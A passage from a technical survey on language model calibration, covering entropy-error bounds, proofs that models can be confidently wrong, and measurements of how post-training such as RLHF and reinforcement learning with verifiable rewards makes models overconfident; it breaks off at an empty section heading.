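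To apply the formula, the network needs the group's total probability and the value of g for each possible next token. It must therefore be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write, but it doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues test this condition by adding a small set of trainable weights to a model and training them to predict the model's final answers from the question alone. This training doesn't require an answer key.

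The full argument has three links, and only one of them has a complete proof.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own distribution of answers, it can easily learn the adjustment. | Partly proved. A small circuit added to the model can compute the adjustment, but there is no proof that training would find it. |
| If a base model can easily learn an adjustment, training leaves little to gain from it. | Assumed. A related theorem covers training that finds the lowest loss among slightly larger networks. |
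| If no such adjustment lowers the loss, the model's confidence is calibrated, and the reverse. | Proved for any grouping of answers. |

The argument predicts calibration when a base model answers directly, but not when the model reasons at length first, because it often can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning. The argument also doesn't apply after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise cross-entropy. More than 650 evaluations by Nakkiran and colleagues broadly agree with these predictions.

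Cao and Vempala (2025) give some theoretical support for the assumption about training in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They study recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on k tokens written by the model than on k tokens of real text, by a margin of a. Making the continuations that trigger the test less likely then lowers the loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token. A slightly larger network can contain both the test and this correction. So if enlarging the network barely lowers the minimum loss, no test of limited size can have a margin as large as a.

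This theorem covers any sufficiently small test, but it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. A margin of 0.1 over ten tokens guarantees a saving of only 0.00025 nats per token, which real training could easily miss. A test of calibration also needs the model's confidence as an input, and a network much smaller than the model may be unable to compute it. The theorem therefore supports the general principle but does not prove that language models are calibrated.

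### From entropy to error

If a model is calibrated, its probability of error on a prediction, e, is one minus the probability of its top choice. Entropy limits e from above. Entropy is the average surprisal of the options, and no option has a lower surprisal than the top choice, so H is at least −ln(1 − e). Rearranging gives

e ≤ 1 − exp(−H)

*Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (Prasad, 2014) derives this bound, due to Feder and Merhav, and shows that it also holds for the average error and average entropy of many predictions. The bound is exact when the model divides its probability evenly. For example, a calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would give each of 365 dates the same probability, so its entropy would be 5.90 nats and its error rate 99.7%.

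When entropy is below one bit (0.693 nats), a tighter bound is that e is at most half the entropy in bits, or 0.72 times the entropy in nats. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, credit this bound to Kovalevskij (1965). If e is at most one half, entropy is lowest for a given e when one other token has all the remaining probability. The entropy of two options is zero bits at e = 0 and one bit at e = 0.5, and its curve lies above the straight line 2e between these points, so entropy is at least 2e bits. If e is greater than one half, the bound follows from e ≤ 1 − exp(−H).

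Fano's inequality gives a limit in the other direction. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) states it for M options as

H ≤ h(e) + e ln(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the top choice is right. The second is the most uncertainty there can be about which of the other M − 1 options is right if the top choice is wrong. The two sides are equal when the other options all have the same probability. For a given entropy, this sets a minimum error.

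| Entropy (nats) | Maximum error, 1 − exp(−H) | Maximum error, half the entropy in bits | Minimum error with 4 options | Minimum error with 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 36% | 12% | 3.3% |
| 0.693 | 50% | 50% | 19% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 63% | 72% | 33% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 86% | no limit | not possible | 15% |

In a calibrated model, very low entropy is therefore strong evidence that the top choice is correct. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues collected from Qwen3-8B had an entropy below 0.01 nats. If the model had been calibrated, its top choice would have been wrong on at most 0.7% of those tokens. High entropy is less informative about accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an entropy of 1 nat is compatible with an error rate from 7% to about 63%.

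Average error can be as high as half the average entropy in bits, but a single prediction can't always reach this bound. A single prediction with an entropy of 0.5 nats has at most a 20% chance of error, and it reaches 20% when one other token has all the remaining probability. With an average entropy of 0.5 nats, an average error of 36% is possible if 72% of the predictions are even splits between two tokens and the rest are certain.

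The link can be much closer in special cases. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) cites a result by Kanaya and Han on choosing among hypotheses using independent observations. As the number of observations grows, entropy and error both fall to zero exponentially at the same rate.

### Why entropy can rank predictions wrongly

With two options, lower entropy always means lower error. With more options, it need not. Compare two kinds of prediction by a perfectly calibrated model:

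| Prediction | Entropy (nats) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on each of two options | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.85 on one option, the rest shared evenly by 100 others | 1.11 | 15% |

The prediction with higher entropy is much more likely to be right, because its 100 alternatives add a lot of entropy but have a total probability of only 0.15. If a test contains equal numbers of the two kinds, entropy has an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than chance, while confidence has an AUROC of 0.70. When a model's whole distribution is calibrated, confidence equals the probability of being right, so no other score computed from the distribution can rank predictions better.

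If two predictions differ enough in entropy, the one with lower entropy is less likely to be wrong. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an entropy of 0.01 nats implies an error rate below 1%, and an entropy of 0.5 nats implies one above 3%. Entropy ranks predictions least reliably when their entropies are similar but some have one strong alternative to the top token and others have many weak ones.

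Selecting answers by entropy also requires more than calibrated confidence. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on two equally common kinds of question. On the first kind, one other answer has the remaining 0.3, so the entropy is 0.61 nats. On the second, ten other answers split the 0.3 equally, so the entropy is 1.30 nats. If the model is right 60% of the time on the first kind and 80% on the second, its confidence is calibrated overall, but 40% of the low-entropy answers are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers.

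Full calibration, in which every probability in the distribution can be trusted, would rule this out. Nakkiran and colleagues think that is too much to expect when there are many possible answers, because there are too many adjustments to learn. A weaker condition is enough here. The general form of their theorem shows that if no adjustment based on entropy would lower the loss, answers at each level of entropy are right as often as their average confidence implies.

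### Where the guarantee applies

Calibration is an average over a particular collection of text. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues strictly covers only questions from the model's training distribution. They argue that training on a large and varied corpus makes a model behave as if it had trained on many ordinary question sets, but they don't expect this for TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues also list prompts that differ greatly from the training text as a source of errors.

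Average calibration can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on every question in a set that is half history and half chemistry. If it is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the chemistry questions, it is calibrated overall but overconfident in chemistry. Adjusting its confidence by subject would lower the loss, so the same reasoning suggests that training should remove this miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues note that for this to happen, the model must be able to recognise which collection a question comes from as well as predict its own answers.

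A model's entropy can stop matching its loss when the model continues its own text. During training, the context is always real text, but in use it includes the model's earlier output and any mistakes in it. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, or a loss of 3.17 nats per token. When it generated long passages, its entropy rose to 4.11 nats per token.

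Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same drift in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They suggest that a model occasionally picks a rare token, and the resulting unfamiliar context makes its next predictions more uncertain. Each tenfold increase in model size shrank the gap between entropy and loss by only about 11% on stories and encyclopedia articles, but by about half on code. An entropy cut-off chosen on human text may therefore flag too many tokens late in a long generated passage.

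Even where calibration holds, it concerns which text is likely to follow, not whether that text is true.

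## Proofs that a model can be confident and wrong

A language model that predicts text perfectly will confidently predict a falsehood wherever the text states one with confidence. A model can also be confidently wrong when all its training text is true. In a broad class of transformers, a model that is confident on one long input must be confidently wrong on another that is nearly identical. Other proofs show only that a model must make errors, which entropy can often detect.

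### Falsehoods that the training text repeats

Suppose a question occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by a popular myth 95 times and by the truth 5 times. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the myth a probability of 0.95, so its entropy is 0.20 nats. Its top choice is the myth, which matches the text 95% of the time but is always false. By the bound in the previous section, a calibrated model with this entropy mispredicts the text at most 14% of the time, but the bound does not limit how often its answers are factually wrong.

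The argument follows directly from cross-entropy being a proper loss. The same reasoning explains the imitative falsehoods that *TruthfulQA* targets. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds that an answer can be true in the most common context but false in the actual one. For example, "Main Street" may be the right answer for many Americans, but it was wrong for the researchers in Oxford who asked.

A model predicts a falsehood with low entropy only if the falsehood dominates in the training contexts that the model treats as similar to the prompt. A model that can distinguish an encyclopedia article from a forum thread may predict the truth in one and the myth in the other. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often real models give low-entropy answers to questions about common misconceptions.

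Training might still favour the truth when true and false statements are equally common. Krestnikov tested this on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, larger than those described earlier. When nothing in a problem predicted which wrong solution would accompany the correct one, the models gave the correct solution about 55% of the probability, compared with the 50% that copying frequencies would give. When the models could learn which wrong solution to expect, the correct one received about 43%. However, the smaller models still gave the correct solution 55.6% when a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

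A model that splits its probability about equally between a true and a false solution is very uncertain, so these experiments don't show low entropy on a falsehood. For the model to be confident in the false solution, that solution would also have to appear more often than the true one in training.

### Errors that a calibrated model must make

Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model makes errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing a response with the simpler task of judging whether a given response is valid. The test for the simpler task is half valid responses from the training distribution and half randomly chosen errors. A language model can take this test by accepting every response to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

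writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between a and b from the previous section, the total probabilities of the accepted responses under the model and under the training distribution.

A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is 2/364. If the birthday never appeared in training, judging whether a date is right is guesswork, so the judging error is close to one half and the writing error is close to 1.

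Kalai and colleagues also work out how many such errors to expect when facts follow no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer, and N the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

writing error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error is 18% with 100 million examples and just under 8% with a million. The share s matters because, by an estimate from Alan Turing, it approximates the chance that the training text never covered the next question. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that didn't include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts one-off facts with regularities such as grammar,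 which recur often enough for models to avoid these errors.

The errors these theorems describe need not be confident. The calibrated model in the earlier birthday example is almost always wrong, but its high entropy is a clear sign of likely error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Each reply looked definite on its own, but the differences between them suggest that the model's distribution was spread out.

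A model that is too simple for its task can also make errors with high entropy. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Its input is "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. A calibrated trigram model splits its probability evenly between "her" and "his", which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats.

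The theorems don't cover falsehoods that a model repeats from its training text. Kalai and colleagues assume that this text is free of errors, and they list copied errors as another cause of false outputs without analysing them formally. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework treats any statement that the source of the documents can produce as a fact, including any myth that appears in the documents.

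The theorems also do not make errors inevitable for every system. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" could avoid errors entirely. But it would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text, because δ would be large.

### Long inputs that differ in one token

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that confident errors can occur without any false text. In their task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and has to copy it.

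The proof relies on a theorem by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. For any model and any tolerance, such as 0.01, there is a fraction such that changing less than that fraction of the input tokens, while keeping the last token the same, moves no next-token probability by more than the tolerance. The fraction doesn't depend on the length of the input, so in a long enough input, changing any single token except the last moves no next-token probability by more than the tolerance.

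The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, if the vectors that encode token positions have bounded size. The widely used rotary encoding meets this condition. The theorem holds because attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, computes weighted averages. When the scores that determine the weights are bounded, no token can have much more than an equal share of the weight, so one token among thousands hardly affects the average.

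Suppose a model copies a string of N zeros correctly and gives each zero a probability of 0.999. Now change the last zero in the input to a one:

1. If N is large enough, the model's probabilities barely change, so it again gives a zero about 0.999 at every position.
2. It therefore writes N zeros. The first N − 1 are correct and the last is wrong.
3. The loss on the last digit is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, but the average loss divides this by N.

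The table assumes that the changed digit has no effect at all on the model's probabilities.

| Length N | Average loss, all zeros (nats) | Average loss, ending in 1 (nats) | Perplexity, ending in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.070 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0079 | 1.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | 1.002 |

The general theorem applies to a model that correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, with a confidence of at least 1 − γ in each digit. For every sufficiently large length, the model copies some other string of that length wrongly, with an average loss at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). The theorem assumes that the model always writes its top choice and that no probability falls below some fixed minimum, which limits the loss from any one error.

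Someone who had the correct answer and checked the loss on each digit separately would find the error, because the loss on the last digit is large. They could not find it from predictive entropy, which is 0.008 nats at the wrong digit, the same as when the model copies the zeros correctly.

If the model samples its digits instead of always writing the most probable one, it needs even more confidence to copy long strings. With a probability of 0.999 on each correct digit, it would copy 1,000 zeros without error only 37% of the time. Veličković and colleagues show that a model confident enough to copy a long string of zeros reliably will most likely also write all zeros when the input ends in a one, provided the string is long enough for the continuity theorem to apply.

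They tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, by asking it to copy both kinds of string at various lengths. As the strings got longer, the model's output distributions and average losses for the two kinds converged, and the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma counts poorly and sometimes predicted that the line or its turn would end early. A small transformer trained only to copy strings of up to 16 digits showed the same overall pattern.

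In a more practical task, Pasten and colleagues gave models 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with one wrong token, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer in only 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 never did. A model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong about one of them. Continuity could explain these results, but the models may also have been bad at spotting syntax errors.

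#### Why training may not fix the mistake

Veličković and colleagues also prove that the training signal from the miscopied strings can vanish. If the average loss on the strings of zeros approaches zero as they get longer, so does the gradient of the average loss on the strings that end in a one. The gradient depends on the difference between the predicted distribution and the one-hot label. That difference is large only at the last digit, and averaging divides the last digit's contribution by N.

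The written proof has a gap because it assumes that the prediction approaches the label at every position, which is impossible at the miscopied digit. The conclusion still follows from the other assumptions. The size of the difference between prediction and label at any position is at most √2 times the loss there, so if the average loss approaches zero, the average difference does too.

The result depends on averaging the losses over each string. The error still produces a strong correction at the last digit, as confident errors always do under cross-entropy. If training summed the losses instead, the gradient would not have to vanish.

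#### How far the result reaches

Neither theorem gives the length at which the problem starts for a particular model, and that length could be longer than any input the model receives in practice. The problem also matters only when a very small part of the input decides the answer. Changing one word in a long document usually doesn't change the right answer to a question about it.

A model can also avoid these confident errors by being less confident. Pasten and colleagues show that a transformer of this kind can't learn to continue both an endless string of zeros and a string in which ones become ever rarer if it must always prefer the right digit by a fixed margin. It can give up one of the strings or the fixed margin. If it gives up the margin, entropy would again provide some warning.

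The theorem does not cover models that scale attention scores with the logarithm of the input length, or models that write out more reasoning as the input gets longer. Pasten and colleagues found that the scaling made models much more sensitive to changed digits. They consider it an open question how powerful the longer reasoning is under their assumptions.

### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

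Average loss can also rank whole models wrongly, even on short inputs. Veličković and colleagues consider questions with two options and a model that has the same confidence, 1 − γ, in every answer. If its accuracy is a, its loss is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

The table applies the formula to three models.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
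| 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The model with 80% accuracy has the lowest loss, and the one with 90% accuracy has the highest entropy. Choosing the model with the lowest loss or the lowest entropy would therefore miss the most accurate one.

At a confidence of 0.99, a model needs an accuracy of 89.3% to match the loss of the calibrated 80% model. At 0.999 it needs 92.8%, and the accuracy it needs approaches 100% as its confidence approaches 1. An underconfident model can lower its loss by becoming more confident, even if it becomes less accurate. The 90% model in the table has a loss of 0.55 nats, and it would have the same loss at a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 76%.

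Whether this is a flaw depends on how people use the model. Someone betting with the stated probabilities would do better with the 80% model than the 85% one. For someone who only reads the top answers, the loss is misleading. Lowering the 85% model's confidence to 0.85 would reduce its loss to 0.42 nats without changing any of its answers.

#### Parity on longer strings

Veličković and colleagues looked for such misrankings in a small transformer that learned to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones (parity). They trained it on strings of up to 16 digits, saved a version every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, and tested each version on new strings.

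On strings of the lengths used in training, loss was a good guide to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 across the saved versions. Entropy also fell as the model improved. On strings of 128 digits, versions with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version had one of the highest losses and one of the lowest entropies.

The continuity theorem suggests that a model can be confident and wrong about parity. Changing the first digit of a string always reverses the right answer, but if the string is long enough, the change barely affects the model's output. If the model is confident about one of the two strings, it gives the same answer for both, and one of those answers is wrong.

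The experiment shows that a relationship between loss and accuracy that holds on familiar inputs can reverse on unfamiliar ones. However, it covers only one small model and one task that is unusually hard for transformers. It also compares versions of the model, so it doesn't measure how well entropy separates right from wrong answers within a version.

#### Separating ranking from confidence

In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) split the loss into a part that depends only on how the model ranks tokens and two parts that depend on its probabilities. For each position in a text, they record the rank of the token that came next. The average loss is then exactly

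error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence term

- **Error-entropy** is the entropy of the ranks. It is low if the observed token nearly always comes first in the model's ranking.
- **Self-alignment** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the observed token has each rank and the typical probability the model gives it at that rank, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1.
- **The confidence term** is the logarithm of the sum of those typical probabilities before rescaling.

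The three models in the table have accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%, and their error-entropies are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.33 nats, so error-entropy orders the models correctly by accuracy. The rest of the loss is self-alignment, at 0, 0.28 and 0.23 nats. The confidence term is zero because the two typical probabilities add up to 1. Changing the temperature affects only self-alignment and confidence, because it leaves the ranks the same.

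Error-entropy is also an incomplete measure of accuracy, because it would be zero for a model that always ranked the right token second. Unlike predictive entropy, it requires the observed tokens, so it can't be used to flag a doubtful answer while the model is in use.

Yan and colleagues measured the three parts in 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families. Only error-entropy fell steadily with model size. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in the smallest models and a smaller share in larger ones. Across all models, a power law in model size explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text, compared with 84% for the whole loss and 2% for the confidence term. The power law fits error-entropy only slightly better than the whole loss, and the comparison mixes model families. But error-entropy's declining share suggests that larger models' loss depends less on ranking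 and more on how they assign probabilities.

### Reasoning that becomes more certain but no more correct

When a model reasons before answering, each step can change the probabilities of its possible final answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that the entropy of these answers can fall without the right one becoming more likely. The table shows an invented question with three possible answers and four steps the model might take next.

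| | Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Finds the right method | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Rules out the second wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Makes a mistake | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Begins to doubt the first wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

Three of the steps lower entropy, but of those three, only finding the right method makes the right answer more likely. Ruling out a wrong answer is sound reasoning, but here all the probability it frees goes to the other wrong answer. Doubting the first wrong answer makes the right answer more likely but raises entropy. A rule that stopped the reasoning when entropy fell below 0.65 nats would accept a wrong answer after two of these steps.

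The proof extends the two-answer example from the first section. The next token moves the probability of the right answer from 50% to either 90% or 10%, with equal chance. Entropy falls either way, but the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability falls by 0.51 on average.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues introduce the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption to rule out such cases. It requires that the correct answer's log-probability rise on average across steps that lower the answer's entropy, though it may still fall at individual steps.

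This is a strong assumption. If the answer probabilities come from letting the model finish its reasoning many times, the right answer's probability before a step must equal its average probability over the possible next steps. Since a logarithm falls more for a loss of probability than it rises for an equal gain, the average change in the right answer's log probability can't be positive. The assumption can therefore hold only if the right answer becomes less likely, on average, on the steps that don't lower entropy.

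For example, suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.8, and its next step moves this to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chance. Only the move to 0.9 lowers entropy. After that move, the log probability of the right answer has risen by 0.12 if the favoured answer is right. If the favoured answer is wrong, the right answer's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, and its log probability by 0.69. Over many such questions, the average change is positive only if the favoured answer is right more than 85% of the time. A model that was right 80% of the time, as its confidence implies, would not satisfy the assumption.

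Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the reasoning in the training text carries information about the answer that follows it, and a model trained on next-token prediction matches the training distribution closely enough, then the model's reasoning carries information about its own answer. That answer can be wrong, because ordinary text also contains reasoning that leads to false conclusions. This result is narrower than the assumption, which they don't derive from any training objective.

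They expect the link to correctness to come mainly from post-training, through worked solutions that end in right answers and rewards for right answers. They expect it to fail in base models, on unfamiliar questions and on problems too hard for the model, but their measurements on sixteen models only partly support this.

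## Measured confidence and accuracy before and after post-training

Base models that answer directly are usually right about as often as their probabilities imply. Post-training tends to raise accuracy but raise confidence more, which makes models overconfident. On average, the overconfident models still give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, and stronger models do so more reliably.

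### Multiple-choice questions

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C), etc., and the model's probability for each letter served as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, and on several other question sets. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

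Results depended on the question format. Without listed options, a model may split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. With lettered options, the models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, and larger models did not do worse on it than smaller ones.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people are likely to prefer. Their probabilities looked miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests, so RLHF had probably sharpened the distributions without otherwise distorting them much.

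OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. Its calibration plots show that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the post-trained version was noticeably worse. Both versions had the same average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and academic exams, so post-training seems to have changed GPT-4's probabilities much more than its choices.

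Models differ greatly in how overconfident they are. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, but GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained versions twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base models and once in the chat format used in practice. The table shows post-training accuracy for the chat format.

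| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained, plain prompt | Calibration error, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
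| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in all six models, by 0.158 on average. Post-training itself accounts for 0.131 of this and the chat format for the rest. In each family, the smaller model ended up with the larger error. Gemma 3 4B's error of 0.42 is about as high as an overconfident model can reach if it is right 58% of the time, so the model must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes the error as covering all four options, but a value this high fits the top choice alone.)

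Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the post-trained models whether a given answer was correct. On average, the models gave the same answer a 0.158 higher probability of being true when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the calibration error by 0.098 on average, though by only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B. This is an easy improvement when asking a model to check its own answers, but it does not change the probabilities with which the model produces those answers.

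### Sampled answers in free text

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to questions without listed options, in more than 650 evaluations. They tested base and instruct (post-trained) models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four datasets:

- GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems in mathematics
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
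- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions that its creators selected because OpenAI's models found them hard

The experiments used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the style the model was supposed to follow. The styles were a single word or phrase, a full sentence and, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning that ends in an answer. Each model answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1.

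As before, the model's confidence is the share of its answers that fall in the largest group of equivalent answers. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.06 because the sample is small. For mathematics, a program extracted and compared the final answers in most cases. For the other questions, a separate language model grouped the answers by meaning.

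| Model and style of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Well calibrated in nearly all evaluations |
| Base, full sentence | Well calibrated in nearly all evaluations |
| Base, step by step | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruct, word, phrase or sentence | Mostly overconfident |
| Instruct, step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, including those with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be wrong about most SimpleQA questions and still be calibrated, as long as its 50 answers vary enough. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. One possible reason is that lettered options also require the model to match each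 letter to its option, which small models do badly.

Base models that reason step by step are underconfident because their final answer is chosen by majority vote. Suppose 30 of the 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 each end in a different mistake. The majority answer is right, but its share is only 0.6. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is around 60%. The entropy of the answers would be 1.87 nats, which is also too high for a majority vote that is rarely wrong. A confidence of 0.6 is accurate for a single solution picked at random, though, because 60% of the solutions are right.

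#### Testing the explanation

These results match the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which requires that a base model can predict its own distribution of answers. They tested this condition on GSM8K with all three answer styles, using five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

For each of the 15 combinations, Nakkiran and colleagues trained an adapter, the small set of added weights mentioned earlier, on the model's own 50 answers to each question, each shortened to its final result. For step-by-step answers, the adapter had to predict the final result without going through the reasoning. They then used 2,000 other questions to measure the KL divergence between the adapter's predictions and the model's actual distribution of answers.

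The model's calibration error was low wherever the divergence was low. Both were high for the step-by-step combinations and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. Most of the badly calibrated cases involve step-by-step reasoning, so something else about that style could explain the pattern. The small model's result is better evidence for the theory, because both values were high without any long reasoning.

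#### Supervised training and preference training

Post-training usually combines several methods, which don't all affect calibration in the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and one with the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of responses that people or other models preferred relative to ones they rejected. The version with preference training was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because cross-entropy is a proper loss and the preference objective isn't, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

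Results from models that answer questions about images are similar. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. The fine-tuning was supervised, which may be why it harmed calibration less than RLHF did in GPT-4. Supervised fine-tuning can still harm calibration, because many passes over a small set of examples can make a model overconfident even with a cross-entropy loss, as the earlier experiments with repeated data showed.

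### Why rewarding correct answers produces overconfidence

Reasoning models usually undergo further training through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates answers to problems, and a program checks them, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training therefore maximises the total probability of correct answers.

This reward is not a proper loss. In the earlier A-or-B example, where A is the right answer 70% of the time, it has the same effect as a loss of 1 minus the probability of the right answer, so the best output puts all the probability on A. Moving A's probability from 0.7 to 1 raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 58% to 70%. But it also lowers the entropy from 0.611 nats to zero, so the model assigns probability 1 to an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

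In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to prove the stronger claim that every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response unless the training objective also rewards entropy. This is not quite right, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. But the reward doesn't keep the probability spread out, and the A-or-B example produces overconfidence even without the stronger claim. Ma and colleagues add that a model's outputs change gradually as its input changes, so near-certainty on the training problems carries over to similar problems that have different answers.

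Reinforcement learning is also bad at correcting confident errors. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates a group of responses to each problem and scores each response by the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 and GRPO samples eight responses. There is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong, in which case the group produces no update. Cross-entropy training on the correct answer would produce almost the largest possible gradient for the same mistake.

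*SCARL* (Ke, Zhou and Wu, 2026) describes a related problem within a group of responses. GRPO gives all the right responses in a group the same score, whether the model was nearly certain of a response or gave it a low probability. It also gives all the wrong responses the same score, so confident errors do not receive a larger penalty.

#### How much confidence rises

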